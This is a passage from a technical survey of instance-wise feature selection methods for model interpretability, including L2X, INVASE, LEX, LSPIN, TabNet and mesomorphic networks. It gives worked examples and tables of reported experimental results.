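The table compares different masks for the earlier Syn4 instance with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5, whose label is 1 with probability 0.12. It assumes that the model L2X explains has learned the Syn4 rule, and that each predictor outputs the correct probability given the values it receives. The loss is the average of −log q over the two labels, in natural logarithms, and the last column adds INVASE's penalty with an example weight of λ = 0.1.

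| Features the predictor receives | Probability it gives to label 1 | Average loss | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X11 | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.665 |
| X1, X2 | 0.34 | 0.494 | 0.694 |
| X1, X11 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.893 |
| none | 0.53 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| X1, X2, X11 and X5 | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.765 |
| all eleven | 0.12 | 0.365 | 1.465 |

In L2X with k = 4, the selector receives all eleven values. Suppose its scores give X1, X2 and X11 a probability of 0.3 each and the other eight features 0.1 in total. The four draws include all three relevant features about 36% of the time. When they do, and the fourth draw repeats one of them, the predictor receives roughly 1, 2 and −0.5 in their usual positions and zeros elsewhere. Its loss is then 0.365, the lowest possible. If X2 is missing, the loss rises to 0.693, and the gradient raises X2's score. But L2X must return four features at the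 end, and any fourth feature gives the same loss, so the explanation will list an irrelevant feature, such as X5 or X9, alongside the three that matter.

INVASE's selector takes the same eleven values and outputs a separate selection probability for each feature. With the probabilities from the example above (0.9 for X1 and X2, 0.8 for X11 and 0.05 for the rest), it draws exactly the right mask 43% of the time. Adding X5 to the three relevant features raises the total loss from 0.665 to 0.765, so training discourages selecting it. But the best selection depends on λ, the penalty per feature. At λ = 0.2, selecting the three relevant features would give a total loss of 0.965, while selecting nothing would still give 0.741.

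A single training step shows why INVASE uses a baseline. INVASE compares its predictions with a recorded label, which for this instance is 0 with probability 0.88 and 1 with probability 0.12. With the right mask, the predictor's loss is 0.127 if the label is 0 and 2.127 if it is 1, although the selector did equally well in both cases. The baseline, which uses every feature, has the same two losses, so the difference is zero and only the penalty of 0.3 remains. If the sampled mask had left out X2 and the label was 0, the difference would be 0.566 and the total 0.766. INVASE would then push against the incomplete mask with more than twice the weight it applies against the right one.

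### The original L2X experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets with ten features each. Two resemble Syn1 and Syn2. A third resembles Syn3, but with a much stronger sine term. In the fourth, a switch feature has values clustered around −3 or +3, and the label depends on one of two groups of four other features, depending on the switch. For each data set, they trained a neural network with three hidden layers and applied L2X, SHAP, LIME and three gradient-based methods to it. They set k to the true number of relevant features, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

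They ranked the features for each of 10,000 instances and recorded the median rank of the relevant ones. L2X did best on the third and fourth data sets. It tied with SHAP and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT on the first, and every method was nearly perfect on the second. But the median can hide a missed feature. With five relevant features, a perfect ranking gives a median of 3. The median is still 3 if the switch feature comes last and the other four come first. A good result on the fourth data set therefore doesn't show that L2X found the switch.

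L2X was also the fastest method once trained, because each explanation takes a single pass through the selector. For 10,000 instances, it took less time than SHAP or LIME, even counting its training time.

The film-review test, in which ten words were enough to reproduce over 90% of a network's answers, also involved human readers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw only the ten selected words and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. Their combined guesses matched the network's answer for 84.4% of 500 reviews. Chen and colleagues compare this with 83.3% in an earlier study where people read the original reviews. The similar results suggest that the selected words made sense to people, but they don't show that ten words are better than the full text, because the margin of error with 500 reviews is about three percentage points.

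"Learning to Explain" also tests L2X on a second network, which reads a review sentence by sentence. Here L2X selects one sentence from each review. Given only that sentence, the network reached the same answer as it did from the full review in roughly 85% of cases, and human readers agreed with the network in 77.4%.

The last experiment used handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The researchers divided each image into 49 square patches, and L2X selected four. The original network, which classified 99.7% of full test images correctly, gave the same answer from those four patches as from the whole image 95.8% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. This test and the ones on reviews evaluated the selections with the original network rather than the predictor trained with the selector. This makes the results more convincing, although the original network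 had never trained on images or reviews with most of their content set to zero.

### The original INVASE experiments

Yoon and colleagues built the six Syn data sets by adding an eleventh feature to the artificial data from L2X. The table gives the true positive rate and false discovery rate, in percent, that they report for INVASE and four of the methods they compared it with. The tree ensemble selects the same features for every sample.

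| Data set | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Syn2 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 54.7 / 39.0 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 56.8 / 37.5 |
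| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 60.0 / 40.0 |

INVASE did best on all three data sets with a switch. On Syn1 to Syn3, where every instance has the same relevant features, the tree ensemble was at least as good. The dissertation gives k = 4 for the other methods on Syn1, but the results in the table can't all have used that value. Syn1 has only two relevant features, so picking four would give a false discovery rate of at least 50%, but L2X's rate is zero.

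Yoon attributes INVASE's lead over L2X mainly to its freedom to vary the number of features. A breakdown of Syn4 only partly supports this. When X11 is negative, three features matter. INVASE found nearly all of them, but 24.6% of its selections were irrelevant, so it picked about four features per instance. When X11 is positive, five features matter, and it picked almost exactly those five. The number therefore varied, but less than it should have. L2X found only 71% of the three relevant features when k was 3, and 85% of the five when k was 5. It missed features even with the right k, so the fixed number can't be the only reason it did worse.

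On Syn5, INVASE almost never selected the switch when X11 was negative. Yoon suggests that the predictor didn't need it. The two formulas have no features in common, so the predictor could in effect learn a separate network for each group. This is a case of leakage. But the two formulas in Syn4 have no features in common either, and INVASE selected the switch there nearly every time. Yoon's suggestion therefore explains how INVASE can leave out a switch, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen.

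With 89 irrelevant features added, for a total of 100, INVASE still found every relevant feature on Syn1 to Syn3, but on Syn4 its true positive rate fell to 66.3% and its false discovery rate rose to 40.5%. L2X had a true positive rate of only 6.1% on Syn1 and did worse than SHAP on four of the six data sets. The two relevant features in Syn1 are useful only together, so a selector has to try both at once to learn that they matter, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

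Yoon also used the selections to train a new predictor on the 100-feature data. On Syn4, a network given every feature had an AUROC of 0.558, meaning it ranked a random instance with label 1 above one with label 0 only 55.8% of the time. A network given the features that INVASE selected for each instance reached 0.787, and one given all seven features that affect the label in any instance reached 0.774. The label depends only on those seven features, so INVASE's selections can't have added information about it. The selections may have made the rule easier to learn by indicating which formula applied to each instance, or the new network may have benefited from leakage.

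The researchers used two collections of real patients' medical records. MAGGIC has 40,409 patients from studies of chronic heart failure, with 31 features each, and the label is death from any cause. The other, which they call PLCO, combines two cancer-screening trials with 38,001 participants and 106 features each, and the label is death from prostate cancer.

| Prediction | AUROC without selection | AUROC with INVASE |
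|---|---|---|
| MAGGIC, 3 years | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| MAGGIC, 5 years | 0.730 | 0.740 |
| PLCO, 5 years | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| PLCO, 10 years | 0.657 | 0.673 |

The standard deviations are between 0.005 and 0.008, so the three-year result for MAGGIC shows no real difference, while the ten-year result for PLCO probably shows a real one. On the three-year MAGGIC task, selecting features first with L2X gave an AUROC of 0.609 and selecting them with SHAP gave 0.641, both well below the result without selection.

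INVASE selected 42.5% of the MAGGIC features on average, or about 13 of 31, and leaving out the rest didn't make the predictions worse. But 13 features is a long list for a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is high. INVASE chose more features for patients with diabetes (about 16) than for those without (about 12). Nobody knows the correct features for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the differences are medically meaningful.

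### Variants

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, look for the k features whose removal changes the model's output most, whereas L2X looks for features that are enough to reproduce the output. They measure the change on the original model and don't train a predictor. On MNIST 3s and 8s, with four patches chosen by their method, the original model gave the same answer as on the full image 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for L2X, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The gap was larger on colour photographs of birds and trucks, 78% compared with 66% when 40% of the pixels were kept. If two patches contain the same information, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so with k = 1 the method may choose neither, even though one of them might be enough to reproduce the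 output.

Correlated features are also a problem for INVASE, which decides on each feature with an independent draw. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* makes the draws depend on each other with a Gaussian copula, a way of linking random numbers without changing the distribution of each one. The network learns which draws should go together. On Syn4, with 100 features and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features, the method found 92% of the relevant features with the copula and 48.5% without it, while INVASE found 62.5%. However, about 42% of the features selected with the copula were irrelevant. The calculation also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, so it is slow for large inputs. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (2020) instead uses mutual information to measure how redundant the features in a group are and how much they reveal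 about the label.

Adamczewski and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice about each feature with weights that add up to 1. For each instance, a network outputs a probability distribution over these weights. Their method multiplies the features by weights drawn from this distribution and feeds the result to the original model, which doesn't change. Unlike a plain list of features, the distribution shows how uncertain each weight is.

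Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps INVASE's penalty for each selected feature but does not learn by trial and error. Its mask entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.7 mixes 70% of the feature's value with 30% of a value drawn at random from the data. Every step is smooth, so the selector can learn directly from the predictor's gradient. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, because a high penalty at the start can leave the selector stuck with a poor choice of features.

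Two other variants use an actor and a critic for different tasks. *Reinforced variable selection* (Le, Bai and Zhou, 2025) uses them to choose the best set of variables for building a prediction model. Yoon's ASAC uses them to choose which measurement to take next, based on the results so far, with a penalty that depends on the measurement's cost. INVASE, unlike ASAC, needs the value of every feature before it can select any, so it can shorten an explanation but can't reduce the number of tests a patient takes.

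## Do these methods explain the trained model, a copy of it, or the data?

A selector and a predictor can either explain a hospital's existing risk model or replace it. What their masks explain depends on whether the training labels come from the data or an existing model, and on whether the predictor is frozen or trained with the selector.

Senetaire and colleagues combine these choices into four regimes in LEX, a framework that covers L2X, INVASE and several related methods. They use "in-situ" for systems that learn to predict the true labels and "post-hoc" for systems that learn to predict an existing model's outputs.

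A small example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose three blood markers, A, B and C, are each either high (+1) or low (−1). A and B always match, C is independent of both, and a patient dies exactly when C is high. The hospital's model has wrongly learned to use only A, and predicts a 98% risk of death when A is high and 2% when A is low. Hiding a marker sets it to zero, and the model predicts a 50% risk when A is hidden. The selector may keep at most one marker, with a small penalty if it keeps one.

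| Regime | Labels | Predictor | What the mask explains | Marker kept in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | True labels | New, learns with the selector | The new model | C |
| Fixed-predictor in-situ | True labels | Frozen | The selector and frozen predictor together | A if it points to the right outcome, otherwise none |
| Self post-hoc | The frozen predictor's output on the full input | Frozen | The frozen predictor | A |
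| Surrogate post-hoc | An existing model's output on the full input | New, learns with the selector | A copy of the existing model | A or B |

In the free in-situ regime, the new predictor learns that C determines the outcome, so, leaving leakage aside, the selector keeps C. The mask is part of how the new model works and gives no information about the hospital's old model. Even for the new model, a single mask may not be the whole explanation, because LEX draws masks at random and averages the predictions over them. If the selector keeps A half the time and C the other half, each mask contains only one marker, but the averaged prediction depends on both.

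The fixed-predictor in-situ regime is the easiest to misread. When A points to the wrong outcome, the frozen model's loss is 3.91 with A and 0.69 without it, so the selector hides A. When A points to the right outcome, the loss with A is only 0.02, so the selector keeps it. The selector can separate these two groups of patients because it receives C as an input. As a result, the masks list no markers for exactly the patients whose outcomes the hospital's model predicts wrongly, even though the model used A for them too. Senetaire and colleagues therefore treat such a mask as an explanation of the whole system, not of the frozen predictor. They suggest this regime for people who can change their model and want to improve its predictions as well as explain them.

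Self post-hoc training comes closest to auditing the trained model. The frozen model reproduces its original answer when given only A, but outputs 50% when given only B or C. However, the frozen model has to process masked inputs, which may not have appeared in its training data, so the result depends on the fill-in value. Surrogate post-hoc training avoids this by training a new predictor on masked inputs, but that predictor can use B just as well as A.

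Each post-hoc regime is also an in-situ regime on relabelled data. If we replace every patient's recorded outcome with the hospital model's output, free in-situ training becomes surrogate post-hoc training, and the rest of the code can stay the same. We therefore need to know which labels the developers used to know what a mask explains.

SHAP has no selector, so it doesn't strictly belong to any of the four regimes. KernelSHAP is closest to self post-hoc, because it runs the original model on masked inputs. But SHAP scores can also come from a copy of the model, called a surrogate. Covert and colleagues note that Frye and colleagues proposed a surrogate for estimating conditional Shapley values, and FastSHAP uses one by default.

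### Where L2X and INVASE belong

Senetaire and colleagues class L2X and INVASE as post-hoc, by which they mean surrogate post-hoc. *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a feature-selecting model for biomedical tables. Like Oosterhuis and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues treat both methods as built-in, and they call them "joint in-model selection". Covert and colleagues distinguish the two methods, saying that L2X trains a surrogate to match another model's outputs, while INVASE explains its own predictor, which learns from true labels.

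Covert and colleagues best describe the methods as published. Under their description, L2X is a surrogate post-hoc method and INVASE is a free in-situ method. *TabNet Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning* instead describes INVASE as learning to "mimic a baseline" while it optimizes the selection, but INVASE's predictor never learns from the baseline's outputs.

A method's classification depends on how it is used. Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector and predictor on true labels and measure how well the predictor predicts those labels, so in their experiments even L2X is a model with built-in selection. INVASE becomes a surrogate post-hoc method if a hospital trains it on the outputs of its existing software.

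Part of the disagreement is about the word "post-hoc". Senetaire and colleagues decide whether a method is post-hoc by the source of its labels. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed, can use labels from either source, so Senetaire and colleagues list it under both fixed-predictor in-situ and surrogate post-hoc. Jiang and colleagues call REAL-X post-hoc because it trains its predictor before its selector. A method can therefore be post-hoc in one paper and in-situ in another even when the papers agree on how it works.

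The distinction also affects comparisons between methods. Senetaire and colleagues trained all their LEX models in-situ, although they class L2X and INVASE as post-hoc. For the image experiments, they trained a separate classifier on full images and explained it with SHAP, LIME and FastSHAP. They scored these explanations and the LEX masks against the same image regions. The LEX masks and the SHAP scores describe different classifiers, so a gap in their results could come from the classifiers as well as the explanation methods.

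### What a good copy proves

Suppose L2X selects marker B for a patient, and its predictor reproduces the hospital model's 98% risk exactly. This shows that B is enough to predict the model's output, but not that the model used B, and in the example it didn't.

The copy hasn't made a mistake here. Covert and colleagues show that a surrogate aims to output

E[f(X) | x_S],

the original model f's average output over all cases that share the selected values x_S. When B is high, A is always high too, so the average is 98%. This is the same quantity that conditional SHAP uses, and it gives credit to unused features for the same reason. Covert and colleagues consider this useful for detecting bias but potentially confusing elsewhere. An auditor may well want to know that ethnicity predicts a lender's decisions even if the lender's model only uses postcodes. A programmer trying to find the input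 that caused a wrong decision needs to know that it was the postcode.

A real copy can also differ from this average. Covert and colleagues define a "subset extension" of a model as a function that accepts any subset of the features, ignores the values of the rest, and returns the model's output when given every feature. KernelSHAP meets the last condition because it calls the original model. L2X's predictor trains only on small selections, so it need not match the original model on a full input. The predictor also trains on selections made by L2X's selector, which makes leakage possible.

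L2X's masks show which features are informative about the true label only if two more assumptions hold: the original model outputs the true probabilities, and the copy outputs the correct probabilities given the selected features. In the example, the original model is wrong, so L2X selects A or B even if the copy is perfect. A medical researcher who reads the masks as facts about disease would miss C, the only marker that matters.

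Anyone with access to the original model can check a selection by running that model on the masked input, as Chen and colleagues did to measure post-hoc accuracy. In the example, B fails this check because the hospital's model outputs 50% when it receives B alone. But a selection that passes may still be incomplete. Suppose a model predicts death if either of two markers is high, and both are high for one patient. Either marker alone reproduces the prediction, so a selection with only one of them passes, even though the model would have made the same prediction without that marker.

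*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) lists "model identifiability" among the problems of explaining a model by selecting features, and tries to improve how the selector is trained. The selector receives the original model's output as an extra input, and an adversarial step screens out relatively unimportant features. The paper reports that this step reduces the identifiability problem and finds more of the necessary features. However, a selector that receives the model's output can easily leak it through the features it selects, so the selections still need checking on the original model.

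### The same layer inside and outside a network

*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) compares embedded and post-hoc versions of a feature selection layer. The layer sits between the input and the first hidden layer of a network and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. These weights are the same for every instance, so the selection is global. In the embedded version, the researchers train the layer's weights together with the rest of the network. In the post-hoc version, they add the layer to a trained network and train only the layer's weights, leaving the rest frozen.

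The two versions also differ in their starting weights and penalties. The original embedded design starts each of the n weights at 1/n and penalizes the distance between their sum and 1. The post-hoc version starts every weight at 1, so that the frozen network initially receives its usual inputs, and uses a standard penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Freezing alone may therefore not explain a difference in results.

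The experiments used two artificial data sets, XOR and SynthA, and three real ones. The label in XOR depends on two of its 50 features, while SynthA has 30 informative features out of 100. The real data are word counts from emails (Spam) and gene measurements from liver and breast samples.

| Data set | Features | Samples | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, embedded layer | Accuracy, post-hoc layer |
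|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 50 | 500 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SynthA | 100 | 3,000 | below 0.916 | 0.954 | 0.916 |
| Spam | 3,000 | 5,172 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| Liver | 22,284 | 48 | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| Breast | 54,676 | 151 | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.970 |

The liver results are weak evidence. A tenth of the 48 samples is about five, so over 15 training runs the three accuracies would correspond to 60, 63 and 62 correct predictions out of 75. The difference on SynthA is more convincing.

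Both versions found the two relevant features in XOR every time. On SynthA, the 30 features with the largest weights in the embedded layer were exactly the 30 informative ones, while the post-hoc layer found about 27 of them. Five other post-hoc methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, found about 29 or more in the same frozen network, so the network probably used nearly all 30 and the added layer seems to have missed some. The post-hoc layer did better on TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained for small tables, where it and KernelSHAP each found about 29 of the 30.

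Neither version was consistently more stable. Suwa and colleagues repeated the training on slightly different samples and compared the top features with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. On SynthA, the embedded layer scored 1.00 and the post-hoc layer 0.76. On the liver data, where each list had 100 genes, the embedded layer scored 0.17 (roughly 30 shared genes) and the post-hoc layer 0.47 (roughly 64). Both versions were unstable on the breast data, which have six classes. The researchers think a single weight per feature can't capture relationships specific to one class.

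Another measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well the classes separate when features with larger weights count for more. On the liver data, the post-hoc layer scored 0.67 and the embedded one 0.57, and no other method exceeded 0.20. But because the score tests whether the weights help to separate the true classes in the data, a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the wrong genes could score badly.

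The researchers also tested the original network directly by setting its top-ranked features to zero. Its accuracy fell markedly after they zeroed two features in XOR, 30 in SynthA and 2,000 in Spam. The post-hoc layer did about as well as the other methods on this test. The Spam result is weak evidence about the ranking, since 2,000 words are two thirds of the input.

It is unclear which regime the post-hoc layer belongs to. Suwa and colleagues write that it learns from "the original model's learned outputs", but they also report that it can make predictions more accurate. Training a layer only to reproduce the network's outputs would be unlikely to correct the network's errors, so the layer was probably trained on true labels. If so, the regime is fixed-predictor in-situ, and the weights describe the network and layer together. The difference matters most when the network is wrong. In the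 three-marker example, training on true labels would push A's weight to zero, although A is the only marker the hospital's model uses.

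## How can a model learn to choose its own inputs while it trains?

A hospital building a new risk model can build feature selection into it by training a selector and a predictor together on patients' recorded outcomes. INVASE does this by trial and error. Most other designs use smooth masks instead, and they differ in how much the mask can vary from patient to patient. The simplest learn a single mask for all patients.

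### One mask for all instances

LASSO works only for linear formulas, and its penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. *LassoNet* (2019) extends LASSO to neural networks. It gives every feature a direct linear connection to the output and lets the feature into the hidden layers only if that connection has a nonzero weight. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) instead multiplies each feature by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and penalizes the expected number of open gates. *GRAFT* (2026), a model for predicting survival times, uses these gates to select the same features for every patient.

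*Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019) selects features without labels. The method picks as many features as the user specifies, and a second network reconstructs all the other features from them. On gene measurements, it improved on a standard set of genes that experts had chosen, and this improvement could reduce measurement costs by 20%.

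On Syn4, a global selector has to keep X1 to X6 and X11, because each matters for some instances. When X11 is negative, only three of the seven features are relevant, so the false discovery rate is 57%. When X11 is positive, five are relevant and the rate is 29%. Dropping X1 and X2 would worsen predictions for half of the instances. Yoon's network predicted almost as well from these seven features as from INVASE's selections, so the main problem with the global list is that it explains individual predictions poorly.

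*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) offers a compromise, in which a network uses a few context variables to set the gates. With X11 as the context, the gates could open for X1 and X2 when X11 is negative and for X3 to X6 when it is positive. But the user would first have to know that X11 determines which features matter.

### LSPIN: gates that depend on the instance

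Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, let the gates depend on every feature. Their method, LSPIN, has a gating network that reads the whole instance and outputs a number μ between −1 and 1 for each feature. During training, the gate for that feature is

z = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + ε)),

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. The predictor receives each feature multiplied by its gate. A gate of 0 hides the feature, a gate of 1 passes it on unchanged, and a gate of 0.8 passes on 80% of its value.

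The noise gives each gate a probability of being open, so the expected number of open gates is a smooth function of the μ values:

Σ Φ((μ + 0.5) / σ), summed over the features.

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is below t. LSPIN adds this sum, multiplied by a weight λ, to the predictor's loss. The probability is Φ(1.6) = 0.945 for μ = 0.3 and Φ(−0.8) = 0.212 for μ = −0.9.

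| μ | Probability that the gate is open in training | Gate at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.159 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.212 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.945 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The noise also lets the model return to a feature after its gate has mostly closed. At μ = −0.9, the gate still opens in about one training step in five, so the gradient can raise μ again if the feature is useful.

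Yang and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 because that value maximizes the penalty's slope at μ = 0, where training starts. The slope there is 0.48. With σ = 0.1 it would be about 0.000015, and the penalty could hardly begin to close any gates.

At prediction time, LSPIN removes the noise and uses max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ)), so the same instance always gets the same mask. For the Syn4 instance with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5, the gating network might output μ = 1 for these three features and μ = −1 for the other eight. The predictor then receives 1, 2 and −0.5 in their usual positions and zeros elsewhere. The training penalty counts 4.27 open gates for this instance instead of three, because the noise during training gives each of the eight closed gates a 16% chance of opening.

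In the artificial experiments for which Yang and colleagues report gate values, fewer than 4% of the values ended up strictly between 0 and 1. An intermediate value such as 0.8 would make it unclear whether the model had selected a feature. The number of open gates varies by instance, as in INVASE, and can be large. On a blood-cell data set with 2,000 genes, LSPIN selected more than 200 genes for 8.6% of the training cells, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting on those cells.

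An optional second penalty makes the selections more stable. For each pair of instances, it multiplies the squared difference between their gates by the instances' similarity, so two nearly identical patients should get nearly the same features. Yang and colleagues point out that without some such restriction, a model with few training instances could select one feature for each instance and memorize the labels. But they used this penalty in only two experiments. In one of them, on marker genes for two types of brain cell, they reversed it to push the gates of dissimilar cells apart.

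### The linear version

LLSPIN is the same method with a linear predictor. Each prediction is an intercept plus the sum of θ × z × x over the features, where the coefficient θ is the same for every instance but the gate z varies.

Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of instances:

- In group 1, y = −2x1 + x2 − 0.5x3.
- In group 2, y = −0.5x3 + x4 − 2x5.

A single linear formula without gates can't fit both groups, but LLSPIN can use −2x1 + x2 − 0.5x3 + x4 − 2x5 for both and close two gates in each group. It found the right features for each group from ten training instances, but with six it missed one feature in the second group. All five features average +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2, so the gating network can easily tell the groups apart, which makes the task easier than it looks.

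The example also works because x3 has the same coefficient in both groups. A gate can shrink a coefficient but can't change its sign. When Yang and colleagues changed the coefficient of x3 to +0.5 in group 2, they had to switch to the nonlinear LSPIN, which found exactly the right features with 480 training instances.

An earlier method, the Localized LASSO, learns separate coefficients for each training instance and pulls those of similar instances together. It has to estimate a new patient's coefficients from neighbours in the training data, whereas LSPIN's gating network can produce a mask for any patient directly. In a breast-cancer survival model based on LLSPIN, the selected features included age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients, while for 1.2% the only selected feature was a lymph-node ratio. Nobody knows the correct features for these patients, so the variation could reflect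 real differences between them or just how the model learned to split them up.

### TabNet: several masks for one prediction

*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) selects features over several steps. At each step, the network produces a mask, processes the masked features and passes some of the result to the next step, which uses it to produce the next mask. The model makes its prediction from the sum of all the steps' outputs. *TabNet* is still in use, for example in *One scale to rule them all* (2026), which predicts how many cells survive proton and carbon-ion radiation.

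Each mask comes from a function called sparsemax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scores for troponin, the heart scan and age are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Sparsemax subtracts 0.4 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The more common softmax function would give age a weight of 0.18, and it never gives any feature a weight of exactly zero.

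TabNet discourages reuse of the same features across steps by multiplying each feature's score by γ − M for every earlier step, where M is the feature's weight in that step's mask. With γ = 1, it multiplies troponin's score in the second step by 0.4, the heart scan's by 0.6 and age's by 1. A larger γ makes reuse easier. TabNet also penalises the masks' entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their weight, to favour masks with few features.

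To combine the masks into one explanation, TabNet weights each step by the sum of its positive outputs. If the first step has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, the explanation is three quarters the first mask and one quarter the second:

| Feature | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Heart scan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Age | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

These combined numbers are only a rough guide to importance. Arık and Pfister note that a mask weight would measure importance directly if the step were linear, but the steps are neural networks. The step weights are also rough, because a step with large outputs gets a large weight even if the final layer multiplies those outputs by coefficients near zero. A zero in one mask excludes a feature from that step only, as with age in the example.

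TabNet's separate masks can also be hard to read. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) shows masks that overlap, with no features clearly standing out, and changes the training so that different masks focus on different features.

### Rationales for text

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) tested their method of predicting from a short rationale on beer reviews, with the reviewers' ratings as labels. Training draws random masks of 0s and 1s over the words and uses the same gradient formula that INVASE later used. It adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word and λ₂ for each switch between 0 and 1 in the mask. The penalty for four neighbouring words in the middle of a review is 4λ₁ + 2λ₂, while for four scattered words it is 4λ₁ + 8λ₂, so training favours phrases.

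People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews were about the beer's appearance, smell or palate. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences marked as being about appearance. A network that used attention weights to pick words reached 80.6%. The selector had learned from ratings, without seeing any marked sentences. Its selections usually made sense to people, but a word can be in the right sentence and still be irrelevant to the rating.

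Recent work keeps the same pair of networks. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a model using rationales from a teacher model, and penalizes the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target number, set as a share of the text's length. With a target of 10%, the penalty pushes the rationale for a 200-word review toward 20 words, even if two would be enough. A penalty for each selected word, as in the method of Lei and colleagues, lets easy reviews have shorter rationales.

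### A different linear formula for each instance

Another group of models doesn't hide features. They produce a separate linear formula for each instance, so that people can read the prediction as a sum of contributions. LLSPIN belongs partly to this group, but its gates can only shrink coefficients that all instances share. In 2024 Arlind Kadra, Sebastian Pineda Arango and Josif Grabocka introduced interpretable mesomorphic networks, which have much more freedom. A neural network reads the instance x and outputs an intercept and a weight for every feature, and the prediction is

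w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) xⱼ, summed over the features.

The weighted sum equals the network's prediction exactly, but many different weights can produce the same sum. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the true formula is y = x1 + 3x2. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 4, y is 14. The network could output the correct weights, 1 and 3, or it could output 7 and 0, which also give 14. Because it can output new weights for every instance, it could predict perfectly while always giving x2 a weight of 0, as if x2 had no effect.

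The original method penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is meant to give short explanations. Hammer and colleagues argue that this penalty makes the problem worse. In their example, the absolute values of the true weights sum to 4. The penalty favours the true weights over 7 and 0, which sum to 7, but it favours 0 and 3.5 over the true weights, because they also give 14 and sum to only 3.5. In general, the formula that gives the same output with the smallest sum puts all the weight on the input with the largest absolute value, counting the intercept as an input that always equals 1.

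This is what happened when Hammer and colleagues trained a network on data from y = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus a little noise. For an instance with x1 = −0.10 and x2 = −0.33, where the intercept is the cheapest choice, the network put nearly everything there:

| | Intercept | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True local formula | 0.968 | 0.667 | 0.905 |
| Original training | 0.593 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
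| With the new penalty | 0.968 | 0.656 | 0.913 |

All three formulas output about 0.6 for this instance, and the two networks were about equally accurate on the test data. With a different kind of network, the original training gave weights of 0.488 and 0.702, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

The new penalty, local fidelity regularization, requires an instance's formula to work for its neighbours too. Training creates artificial points between the instance and similar ones, applies the instance's formula to them, and penalizes the squared difference from the network's own predictions for those points. Weights of 7 and 0 are penalized because they give the wrong answer as soon as x2 changes. Weights that keep the penalty low therefore show how the prediction would respond to a small change in a feature, which SHAP scores often don't.

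The penalty raises the training loss for unfaithful explanations, but it does not guarantee faithful ones, as Hammer and colleagues say it does. It also tests the formula only at points that resemble the data. If blood markers A and B always match in the data, they also match at every artificial point, so the penalty constrains the sum of their two weights but not how the network divides that sum between them.

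Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit the formulas by regression instead of letting a network output them. Their method, TICL³, starts from a foundation model for tables, a large pre-trained network that can predict a new row after reading some labelled rows, without further training. TICL³ then works in four steps:

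1. It fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for all the training rows.
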